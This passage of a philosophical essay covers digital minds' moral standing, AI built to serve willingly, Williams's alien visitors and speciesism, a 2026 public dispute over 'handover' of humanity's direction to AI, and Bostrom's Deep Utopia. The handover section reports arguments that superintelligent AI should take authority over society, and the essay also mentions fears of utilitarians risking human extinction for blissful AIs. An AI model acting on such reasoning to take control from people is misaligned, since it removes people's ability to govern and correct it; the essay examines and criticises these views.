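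This bargain is attractive before anyone knows who will be in charge. Once that is known, a strict utilitarian would still want the last 0.01%, and the digital minds might be able to take it. Shulman and Bostrom recognize this problem and suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that *want* to keep the bargain. Human safety would then depend on someone having designed those wishes correctly.

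### Could anyone matter more than a human?

Super-beneficiaries needn't have a higher moral status than we do. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might have higher status. It could have much more of something that already gives humans their standing, such as the capacity for joy, reason or friendship. It could have a new capacity that we can't imagine. Or it could be impossible to count, like the AI citizens that split and merge, which makes it unclear how to apply the rule that each person counts once.

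People who believe in human equality have a good reply to the argument from greater capacities. We don't think that a moody man who feels more joy and suffering than his placid sister deserves more consideration, or that clever people deserve more than slow ones. Schwitzgebel concludes that there is plausibly a threshold above which everyone has full and equal standing, in which case a superhuman being would be our equal. Its interests could take priority over ours only if it had so much more of the relevant capacity that the difference became one of kind, or if those interests were so rich that they outweighed ours in practice despite our equal standing.

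The philosopher David DeGrazia is less willing to stop moral ranking at the human level. Wilson (2012) reports in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* that DeGrazia argues that beings as far beyond persons as persons are beyond animals would have as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals. Wilson points out that this argument presupposes that persons are not all morally equal.

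Much depends on what the threshold measures. If it measures happiness or intelligence, it looks suspicious that the line falls just below us. If it marks the ability to answer for one's actions by giving reasons, there may be no higher level to reach, since anyone who can do this at all is already a person whom others must reason with. This is a better defence of equality, but infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities would need protection on some other ground. It also doesn't rule out the unknown capacity. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who thinks moral standing rests on several features has no clear reason to believe humans have all of them. That is true, but we can't act on a feature that nobody can describe, and a tyrant could easily claim to have it.

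Even if some beings had higher moral standing than ours, they wouldn't necessarily be free to sacrifice us. Someone who can save either a drowning child or a drowning dog may choose the child without thinking that she could drown the dog for the child's amusement. The arguments for superhuman standing support priority in a rescue much more directly than they support permission to do harm.

The possibility might also be a reason not to create such beings. Shulman and Bostrom report a similar argument from Nicholas Agar, who thinks beings with greater status, power and capacity for well-being could come to have claims that harm humanity. If morality concerns only people who already exist, we lose nothing by not creating these beings. But that principle would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people reject its strict form.

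### Servants who want to serve

Nozick asks, without answering, whether it would be all right to breed "natural slaves who would be contented with their lots", and whether we did this to animals when we domesticated them. He raises the question because a view that counts only happiness seems to give no grounds for objecting, and he takes this to show that such a view is incomplete even for animals.

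Nozick does answer a related argument. Meat-eaters sometimes say that farm animals benefit from farming because they wouldn't otherwise exist. Nozick imagines a couple who have already had all the children their society allows. They propose to have one more and kill it at three, or twenty-three, arguing that it would otherwise never live. Hardly anyone would accept this. His explanation is that people have claims once they exist, even against a creator who made them in order to violate those claims.

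A creator's purposes therefore don't determine what the created person is for. Nozick remarks in a footnote that some people think it good to do the will of a higher being who made us, but that presumably nobody would think so if we turned out to be the toys of a superpowerful child from another galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom cite a similar principle, that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status however they came to exist.

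None of this settles the case of the contented servant. Killing the couple's child violates an obvious claim, since the child presumably wants to go on living. But a servant made to love serving may have no complaint at all. Under Nozick's principle, the servant keeps whatever claims it has regardless of what its maker intended, but the principle doesn't specify what those claims are. Philosophers who object to building AI of this kind have to identify a claim that the servant keeps even if it is content.

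Epoché Magazine (2024) bases its objection to making minds to serve on the Kantian rule against treating persons merely as means. If artificial persons are self-aware, rational and capable of moral choice, the rule covers them, and making them only to serve us breaks it. But a farming couple who have a child partly because they need help with the harvest do no wrong if they also care about the child for its own sake. A company that gave its artificial workers time, resources and a real chance to do something else might make the same defence.

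In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing a mind to serve willingly is wrong because it violates the servant's autonomy. In *Against Safety and Alignment* (2025), Schwitzgebel appeals to self-respect, using the example of Klara, the devoted robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara makes several people happier and nobody unhappy, and she does almost exactly what her owners would want. Schwitzgebel thinks nobody should build a being like her, because she lacks adequate self-respect and so fails in her duties to herself, though through no fault of her own.

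A defender of such servants could reply that devotion isn't always servile. Some nurses and parents put others first all their lives, and we admire them. But a nurse can usually say what she gives up, and she could refuse if her patients abused her. If Klara would serve even an owner who treated her with contempt, we can learn as little from her willingness as from that of Harbour's members.

Defenders also question the comparison with humans. Most people would be horrified by a plan to engineer children who love to serve. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that part of the horror comes from thinking that the engineered wish suppresses other wishes the child has underneath. A digital mind might have no such hidden wishes. There is also no obvious default to leave alone, as there is with a child's genes, because programmers have to give the system some preferences. Both points are fair, but they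 don't justify every choice, just as having to choose a child's school doesn't entitle parents to choose the one that will make her most useful to them.

A mind that wants to serve us also differs greatly from one that merely wants to respect our interests while it lives its own life. Shulman and Bostrom describe the second kind when they suggest that makers might add a preference for respecting the interests of the existing human population in a "light touch" way. The worry about self-respect hardly applies to such a mind, although its makers would still have chosen some of its values to protect themselves.

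In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss *human-grade AI*, meaning AI that deserves as much moral consideration as an ordinary human. Two of their four design policies urge caution wherever different moral theories, or different theories of consciousness, would give very different advice. A contented AI servant seems to be such a case, because someone who counts only happiness may see a million of them as a great good, while a Kantian may count each one as a wrong.

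### Answering a signal

In all these cases we know something about the other minds because we have met them or made them. Nozick's short story "R.S.V.P.", published in *Commentary* and later in his collection *Socratic Puzzles*, is about whether to answer signals from other civilisations when we may know almost nothing about the senders. Sanchez (2008), in *Perils of SETI*, calls it "morbidly delightful" and connects it with the danger of advertising our presence to unfriendly aliens.

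The decision is hard partly because a signal is evidence about its sender. The more that fear of being found keeps friendly civilisations silent, the more reason everyone has to distrust a signal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 civilisations are hostile, and half of those send signals as bait. If only 1 in 100 of the friendly ones sends anything, then 50 hostile civilisations and 99 friendly ones are signalling, and a signal has about a one in three chance of coming from a hostile source. If half of the friendly civilisations signalled too, the chance would fall to 1%, which is the hostile share of all civilisations.

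Caution looks sensible because so much is at stake. If destruction would be a thousand times as bad as a friendly exchange would be good, replying is worthwhile only if the chance of hostility is below about one in a thousand. Cato Unbound (2014) reports a similar conclusion from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the risks of very loud radar signals outweigh the rewards even if a hostile listener is unlikely.

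But if every civilisation reasons this way, they may all stay silent for no good reason. Zaitsev (2011), who took part in sending messages to other stars in 1999, suggests in *Rationale for METI* that we may hear nothing because each civilisation's own experts have frightened it out of transmitting. A galaxy full of friendly listeners would then sound the same as an empty one, or one where everybody is hiding from a killer, so we can't infer from the silence that the cautious were right. Caution can also favour transmitting, since a friendly civilisation might be able to save us from a disaster we couldn't survive alone.

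Nobody has to get humanity's agreement before replying to an extraterrestrial signal. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that people have deliberately transmitted messages into space since 1962, when one was sent to Venus, and that no policy guides or limits them. A message to a star fifty light years away could not bring an answer for at least a hundred years, so its senders would not be alive to deal with any reply.

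## Williams's alien visitors: loyalty to humanity against an impartial view

In *The Human Prejudice* (2008), the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams imagines alien visitors who have arrived on Earth, mean well and have plans for improving human society. He uses this example to defend giving human beings special consideration simply because they are human, a habit that many philosophers think is indefensible.

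Critics call this habit *speciesism*, by analogy with racism and sexism. Peter Singer, one of the best-known critics, thinks that how seriously we take killing a creature should depend on traits such as whether it is aware of itself as existing over time, not on its species.

### Important to us

Williams begins by denying that there is a cosmic point of view from which human beings have some fixed importance. In the Renaissance almost everyone thought there was. Some found humans splendid, while Luther found them wretched but still thought their fall was of central concern to God. Williams thinks that people who now call us specks in a vast universe still assume such a point of view and only rate us lower from it, though they may believe they have given up the idea. If there is no such point of view, human activities can't be insignificant from it, and they matter or fail to matter only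 from our own.

People can therefore put humans first without believing that humans matter more in absolute terms. Humans matter more *to us*, which Williams calls "hardly surprising". When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how clever they are.

Williams argues that loyalty to humanity works differently from racism, though a racist might seem able to defend loyalty to his own race in the same way. Few racists or sexists have thought that "he's black" or "she's a woman" was a sufficient reason by itself. They either discriminated without giving reasons or, when challenged, claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims were relevant to who should get a job or a vote, but they were false and helped sustain the system. "It's a human being" does work as a reason by itself. Adding that humans have literature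 doesn't strengthen it, because it is hard to see why having literature should make it acceptable to eat pigs but not people.

Someone could answer that the world is better for containing language and culture. Williams thinks this brings back the idea of a cosmic scale of importance, and that it isn't clear why humans should rank highest on it, given how spectacular insects are. He makes a similar reply to Singer's appeal to self-awareness. If self-awareness matters because we value it, then being human matters too, because we also value that. If self-awareness is supposed to matter regardless of what anyone values, then we are imagining that the universe favors the properties we happen to have.

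This leaves Williams and his critics level, though it may appear to favor him. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that critics of human privilege needn't take a cosmic point of view either. A woman who thinks that a pig's pain matters as much as a child's is also judging from a human point of view. Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but accepts something close to this. He thinks Williams has no real argument against people who value sentience and not humanity as such, except that their values have no firmer foundation than his.

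### What the visitors want

Other animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so the only moral question about them is how we should treat them, but alien visitors who could argue with us would also have views about how to treat us. For Williams, two cases are easy. If the visitors wanted to eat us, we would fight them as we would fight a tiger. It would be crazy to debate whether their superiority gave them the right to eat us, a question that Nozick's hierarchy of statuses raises. If they came to help, in ways we recognised as help, we would have little to decide.

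In Williams's first hard case, the visitors are disgusting. Their faces seem to seethe with worms, but they are benevolent and only want to live with us, "rather closely". Some philosophers would say that the visitors' kindness matters morally and their appearance does not. Williams asks whether that answer would still satisfy us if the visitors also wanted, in their unaggressive way, to make the world more disgusting.

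In the second case, the visitors are moderately good-looking and extremely benevolent and reasonable. They have been much more successful than humans at running peaceful societies. They have also found that they need to run them, because too much self-assertion by a species, or even too much cultural autonomy, is destructive. So they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of our cultural and other peculiarities. Williams doesn't specify whether humans could refuse.

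Williams expects humans to split into collaborators, who join the visitors on principle and not out of fear, and resisters, who rally under banners such as "Defend humanity". He thinks utilitarians would probably be collaborators. He compares the resisters to Basque separatists, who see their cause as ethical even though "Basque" isn't an ethical concept. The ethical concept is loyalty to one's people or, for the resisters, to one's species. Williams's main lesson from the story is that we already have this concept. We use it whenever we help someone because they are human. We never have to spell it out, since no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

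### "Which side are you on?"

Williams then follows the collaborators' reasoning to its end:

1. The collaborators rely on moral principles that they share with the visitors.
2. Those principles may not explain how two very different species could live together. The best arrangement might then be a pact to keep the peace at a distance.
3. If the species do live together, the shared principles need not protect human peculiarities. The visitors may be able to see that even tolerating them leads to instability and injustice. On these assumptions, the collaborators are right.
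4. The visitors might also conclude from our history that we can't be reformed, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone.
5. Collaborators who are reluctant to accept this can't be sure that their reluctance isn't one more self-serving prejudice.

Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?" He claims that the collaborators have given up what they would need to refuse with confidence if the visitors wanted to remove us. He doesn't claim that benevolent visitors would want this, or that the collaborators would have to agree to it.

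Williams's question challenges anyone who ranks futures impartially, whether by their total value or by their value as a fraction of the best future we could reach. On such a ranking, a future without humans is better if it scores higher, and our attachment to our own kind is no reason to doubt the result. Williams hasn't proved that such rankings are mistaken, but he has shown that people who rely on them must be prepared to accept this implication.

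The fifth step is strong against impartial views that only rank outcomes, but much weaker against those that also limit what anyone may do to bring them about. Someone who believes in side constraints, as Nozick did, can tell the visitors that killing or brainwashing people is wrong whatever good would come of it. The same rule would protect the visitors from us, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

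The story may also make loyalty look better than it usually is. Williams observes that many people distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans are the weaker group in the story, but they dominate animals. A reader could side with the resisters and still doubt that species loyalty excuses much of what happens on farms. Williams himself says that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals.

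### Singer and Savulescu object

According to Grau, Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever decide that humanity had to be removed. But if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, Singer thinks we should resist the instinct to back our own tribe and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Grau admires his candour, but doubts that argument will ever fully reconcile philosophers who let theory overrule ordinary attitudes with those who don't. Singer's answer is consistent, but it won't persuade a resister who thinks loyalty is part of what is right.

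The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues in more detail that racists could treat race exactly as Williams treats humanity, as a reason that needs no support, and that it is only an accident that they usually haven't. Grau replies that Williams is describing how these attitudes actually work, and that an accidental fact about us can still be a deep one. That is true, but we would think no better of a society in which "he's white" needed no support. Williams concedes that this difference between racism and favouring humans doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. His observation that animals can't demand a justification separates speciesism from racism more clearly, but it wouldn't apply to visitors or machines that can demand one.

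Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines that we discover half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't care much, so he concludes that species can't be what matters to us. Grau answers that the case shows only that we don't care about the biologist's concept of a species. The everyday concept of a human being is older than genetics and would cover our silicon neighbours. It also shapes what we do in ways that sentience and rationality can't explain, such as our not eating our dead. This is a good reply, but it makes the boundary of humanity less definite. If silicon people count as human because they have always lived among us as humans, an artificial mind that grew up in a human family might one day count too.

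Another objection, from Savulescu, is to Williams's general view that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have. On this view, Savulescu argues, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that Williams counts loyalties, projects and emotional habits as motivations, and that reflection and imagination can lead from these to new concerns. An indifferent father may therefore have a reason to care. Grau adds that if some reasons don't depend on our motivations, they could include reasons to care about humanity. This second reply is better because it works whichever theory of reasons is correct.

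Singer and Savulescu do better against Williams's attack on the *ideal observer*, an imaginary figure who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Many utilitarians use this figure as a model of impartiality. Williams thinks that anyone who really took in all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would also take in all the happiness. Grau suggests that no sane being could bear so much pain, however much joy came with it. He may be right, but a utilitarian needs only the sum of happiness and suffering, which someone could in principle estimate without experiencing it all.

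Savulescu argues that self-interest could justify resisting the visitors even if morality favoured them. Grau says that this changes the subject, since Williams wanted to know whether an impartial moralist could justify resistance on moral grounds. Savulescu comes close to conceding that such a moralist couldn't when he writes that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

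Savulescu's essay extends Williams's argument from aliens to beings that people might make, namely enhanced humans and their posthuman successors. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) raises a suspicion about utilitarians that closely resembles Williams's. In *Suicidal Compassion*, he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

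### Changing the story

The visitors could be right about all the facts. They might have reliable records showing that 60% of the species that governed themselves were extinct within a thousand years, compared with 1% of those the visitors managed. A resister could reply that self-government is worth the risk, or ask whether the visitors had taken on only species that were already peaceful. But if the figures applied to us, management would cut our chance of extinction by 59 percentage points. Anyone loyal to humanity has an excellent reason to want it to survive, so a collaborator and a resister could both sincerely answer "ours" when Williams asks which side they are on. His question would distinguish between them only if the visitors wanted to get rid of us.

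Unlike Williams's alien visitors, a superintelligence would arrive only if people chose to build it. The bioethicist James Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, uses this difference to argue for what he calls a strict immigration policy for machine minds. Nicholas Agar had opposed radical human enhancement partly because beings we couldn't understand would rule us, even if they were benevolent. Hughes thinks this argument is weak against gradual, democratic enhancement but strong against alien machine minds, since nothing obliges us to create beings that will replace or govern us.

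A new AI system would also lack the visitors' best credentials, which are a long record of running peaceful societies and moral views they reached independently of us. If the system agreed with its maker that it should be in charge, its agreement would be weak evidence, because its maker would have shaped its views.

Williams considers humans who are divided over the visitors, but he doesn't discuss who should decide whether to accept their management. If 40% of people accepted and 60% refused, Nozick might let the 40% form managed communities and leave everyone else alone. The visitors couldn't agree to that if they thought independent communities would endanger the managed ones. Loyalty to humanity doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't determine who may answer for humanity.

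### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, people publicly disagreed about a similar proposal. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes *handover* as an outcome in which humanity survives but entrusts its future direction to AI. She quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully *aligned*, meaning roughly that it had the right goals, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

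Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, not to put it in charge. They compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

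Executives at rival companies took the resisters' side. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." In an October lecture, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, had attacked what he calls the "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." He thinks people in the industry share the consensus because handover seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Ball pointed out that AI had displaced far fewer workers than believers in the consensus would once have predicted. He admitted that he could be wrong, and that many basic tenets of liberalism might have to go if autonomous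 AI companies began to beat human competitors.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI complete a task from letting it govern society, which he called "a terrible idea", a phrase Altman had also used about handover that month. His position on tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug was more mixed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different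 in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

Not everyone believed him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. He also cited Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, though the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public.

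The case for handover resembles the visitors' case for managing us, since both start from a better record at preventing harm. The comparison with self-driving cars supports only part of the case for handover. A car's better safety record is a good reason to let it steer, but the passenger still chooses the destination. The visitors and Alexander's godlike AI would also choose our goals.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government captures this difference, but it is hard to apply. An AI that decides which patients get scarce organs is completing a task, but it is also deciding who lives. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. A better test might be whether people can overrule the system and take the job back. A hospital that can return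 to its old rules next year has delegated a decision, but it has given up much more if nobody there could still run the old system, even if no one voted to give that up.

Unlike Bernard Williams's reply, Amodei's also appeals to legitimacy and self-determination. Visitors could claim these principles for themselves, so people can oppose handover on these grounds without any special loyalty to their species. But the principles might permit a handover that people had freely voted for. Anyone who still objected would need another reason, such as the claims of later generations who had no vote, or the kind of loyalty that Williams defends.

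The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that opposing handover is a plan. He says every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, executives who reject handover while racing to build superintelligence are making handover more likely.

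## Bostrom's solved world and Nozick's experience machine

Even if people kept control of superintelligent machines that did everything they were asked, people would still have to decide how to live. Nozick considered a simpler version of this problem in the same chapter as his superior beings. He asked whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. If something does, it might matter for animals too, and then their pain wouldn't be the only limit on what we may do to them.

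In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, and it seems that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, you don't know that you're in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

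Nozick expects you to refuse, for three reasons. You want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. You want to be a certain kind of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. And you may want contact with something deeper than a world that people made.

He then imagines other machines that would meet some of these complaints. A *transformation machine* turns you into the sort of person you'd like to be, but he thinks you still wouldn't use it and then enter the experience machine. A *result machine* produces in the actual world any result you would have produced, so you could no longer object that you weren't making a difference. He is most disturbed by the machines' "living of our lives for us".

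In 1989 Nozick retold the story with friendly beings from another galaxy supplying the machines. He said the example is "designed to isolate one question", whether only our internal feelings matter to us, so objecting that nobody could build the machine misses the point. He also gave an example without technology. Few of us would wish our children a very satisfying life in which their friends only pretended to admire their work and their own children secretly detested them, even if they never found out. This example is harder to dismiss than the tank, because most of us have known somebody who was deceived.

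### Reversing the starting point

Many philosophers have used the machine to reject *hedonism* about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Most people refuse Nozick's offer. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that Dan Weijers put the 1974 story to 79 people and only 16% said they would plug in. But those who refused may have had reasons other than caring about reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of them had ignored some condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would fail. Others may have had *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

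In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, de Brigard (2010) tested for this bias by telling undergraduates that they had been living in an experience machine all along and asking whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions. In one, the students' real selves were in a maximum-security prison. In another, they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The third gave no details.

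Weijers tried to avoid favouring either the machine or reality by asking people to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in each and had enjoyed the machine far more. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) later tested a tidied-up version of Nozick's offer on American online workers, and then a version in which their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

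| The choice | Number asked | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Plug into Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up to an unknown life | 24 | 46% |
| Advise Boris | 82 | 54.5% |
| Plug into the tidied-up machine | 140 | 42% |
| The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 101 | 68% |

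De Brigard concludes that refusing Nozick's machine is no evidence that people value reality, since they may want to keep the life they know. His later chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds that people may be avoiding risk.

The surveys don't support such a strong conclusion. The Monaco result comes from only 24 students, and anyone who wakes from the machine loses their friends and family as well as a familiar routine. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) illustrates this loss with a philosopher who returns to reality and finds that his father isn't the man he knew as Dad. Someone who goes back into the machine for that man may still value reality, but value him more. The last two rows of the table suggest that other people are a large part of why we would stay out of the machine.

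Status quo bias also explains only part of the difference between 16% and 54.5%. In his 2018 slides, Weijers attributes 16 points of this roughly 40-point gap to removing distractions from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to splitting the stranger's past equally between the two lives.

Rowland points out that people may value both pleasure and reality. They would then choose the machine when it is much more pleasant than real life and refuse it when the two are close, which fits the difference between the prison and Monaco. Rowland told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality, and 73 advised him to choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this study because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that it made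 no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. The study shows that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be tiny.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. The encyclopedia reports that when Hindriks and Douven offered people a pill instead of a machine, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The offer itself was partly different, though, because the pill would change how people felt without cutting them off from the world. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* presents evidence that philosophers are not immune to these biases. In his tests, they were only slightly more consistent than other people.

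Weijers suggests that intuition works by matching a new situation to situations we remember. If a story is sparse or fantastic, we fill it in with details from our own past, so a reader who imagines the tank may be reacting to a hospital bed. Readers comparing possible societies nearly always start from their own, so their first reluctance about a strange one is weak evidence that it is worse. They can check this reaction with the *reversal test*, which Weijers takes from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Readers imagine that they already live in the other society and consider whether they would leave it for their current one. If they would stay wherever they started, their preference probably reflects attachment to the familiar more than the merits of either society.

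### From better laws to redesigned people

Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* dealt with how advanced AI could go wrong. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that it goes right and asks what people would then live for. He describes five kinds of utopia, each further from ordinary life than the one before. Daniel S. Smith lists the first three in his review on a Times of Israel blog, and Bostrom's own summary covers the other two.

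1. **Better government and culture.** People live under better laws and customs, which might be feminist, Marxist or something else.
2. **Post-scarcity.** Resources are abundant, but people have to work to put them to use.
3. **Post-work.** Nobody has to work for a living, though some people may choose to.
4. **Post-instrumental.** No practical purpose requires human effort of any kind.
5. **Plastic.** People can also redesign human nature, including their own bodies, abilities, feelings and desires.

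Hume's society of abundance is of the third kind. The fourth and fifth resemble Nozick's result machine and transformation machine, except that nobody has to float in a tank or believe anything false. Bostrom calls this condition a *solved world*, but he accepts in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024) that status would still be scarce.

Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. *Shallow redundancy* means that machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture that teaches them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. *Deep redundancy* means that machines could do almost anything better, including what people do to improve themselves. Tiny robots could exercise your muscles while you slept, and an AI could edit your brain to add a language you had never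 studied.

A retired gardener is redundant only in the shallow sense. Nobody pays her, but her roses will die if she stops watering them. Under deep redundancy, the roses thrive whatever she does, and a machine can even supply the sore back and the sense of achievement if she misses them. In the podcast, Bostrom compares practical needs to the exoskeleton that gives an insect its shape. He wonders whether people without such needs would become "contented pleasure blobs".

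### Raising a child whom nobody needs you to raise

Ginevra Davis writes in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that Bostrom doesn't exempt parenting from the loss of purpose, though many people would say that they would still have their children. If an AI nanny would be better for a child than its own parents, what he calls "D.I.Y. parenting" would always do some harm. A hypothetical mother, Ruth, could hand her two-year-old son, Sam, over to such a nanny. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom goes through his answers to the loss of purpose in order, and each one works differently for Ruth.

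He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly and which might be the most important thing. Ruth could have more joy than any parent has ever felt. But a drug could give her that joy without Sam, so this answer has the same defect as Nozick's tank. She wants her son to flourish, and just feeling that he is wouldn't be enough.

Bostrom then adds *experience texture*, the pleasure people could take in contemplating something worthwhile, such as beauty, truth or goodness. Ruth could watch Sam learn to talk and understand what was happening far better than parents can now. This answer at least requires Sam, or something very like him, but Ruth only watches while the nanny does the work. Contemplation might also lose its appeal in a very long life. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom isn't sure whether someone living for a billion years would run out of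 art to appreciate. He suggests that they could keep adjusting what they found interesting and learn to notice ever finer differences.

The next answer is artificial purpose, which people would get from arbitrary goals like those of golf and the other games in Danaher's virtual utopia. Ruth could likewise resolve to raise Sam without any help from machines. But artificial purposes work best when nobody else has much at stake in the result, as in golf, and Sam might suffer if the nanny would have comforted him better. Ruth could still build him a treehouse by hand, because he would lose little if it came out crooked.

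Bostrom thinks other people can also give us purposes that we haven't simply made up. If you care about a friend's wishes, and your friend wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. This is his best answer for parents. If Sam wants his mother to read to him, only she can satisfy that wish. Bostrom adds that we could give friends a purpose by deliberately coming to want something from them. That seems harmless between adults, but in a plastic world Ruth could also have Sam designed to depend on her. Her purpose would then be real, but she would have made her son needier to get it. Parenting also takes up little of a very long life, as the writer Calum Chace notes in his account of the book. If Ruth lived for 10,000 years, twenty years of raising Sam would be 0.2% of her life.

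Finally, Bostrom appeals to what he calls *quiet values*, such as honouring ancestors, keeping up traditions and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which we can't see by day because the sun is too bright. Pain and injustice now take up most of our moral attention, and without them we could attend to subtler reasons. For example, Ruth could continue a family tradition by singing Sam her grandmother's lullaby, which a robot couldn't do even if it sang the song perfectly and she sang it badly.

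Whether a lullaby could justify keeping Sam from a better nanny depends on how much he would lose. If his life would be worth 100 with the nanny and 99 with Ruth, few people would say that Ruth harmed him by raising him herself. Parents today may choose a slightly worse school so that their children can live near their grandparents. If the figures were 100 and 60, quiet values wouldn't justify the loss. The claim that D.I.Y. parenting always does harm is plausible only if anything less than the best counts as harm.

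Ruth's life might also be meaningful even if she did nothing useful. Hammerton reports that on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good around us isn't enough, and he develops a theory on which it can be. Many of us would agree that a bedridden grandmother who adores Sam has a meaningful life, though she can do nothing for him. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory against its rivals, or explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure and beauty. This is a serious gap, because without such weights we can't tell whether Ruth is better off than a parent today.

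In a plastic world, Ruth could also remove her wish to be needed. That would end her distress, but it would be a poor argument for living there, since the same change could make her content almost anywhere.

### The particle accelerator

Near the start of the book, Bostrom argues that such a remote condition is worth thinking about because we may soon face large choices about the future we want. He also thinks that the solved world can serve as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", which creates extreme conditions so that we can study the basic components of our values. For example, people value cooking partly because they need to eat. We can imagine that they no longer need to cook and ask whether they would still care about it. If they would, they value it at least partly for itself.

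Hammerton likes this idea but complains that Bostrom never returns to it, and that the book has no proper conclusion setting out what the exercise achieved. On the podcast, Bostrom says he wanted to put readers in a good frame of mind for deciding what they want from the future, rather than argue for a thesis. This explains the book's form, but readers have to work out for themselves which values passed the test.

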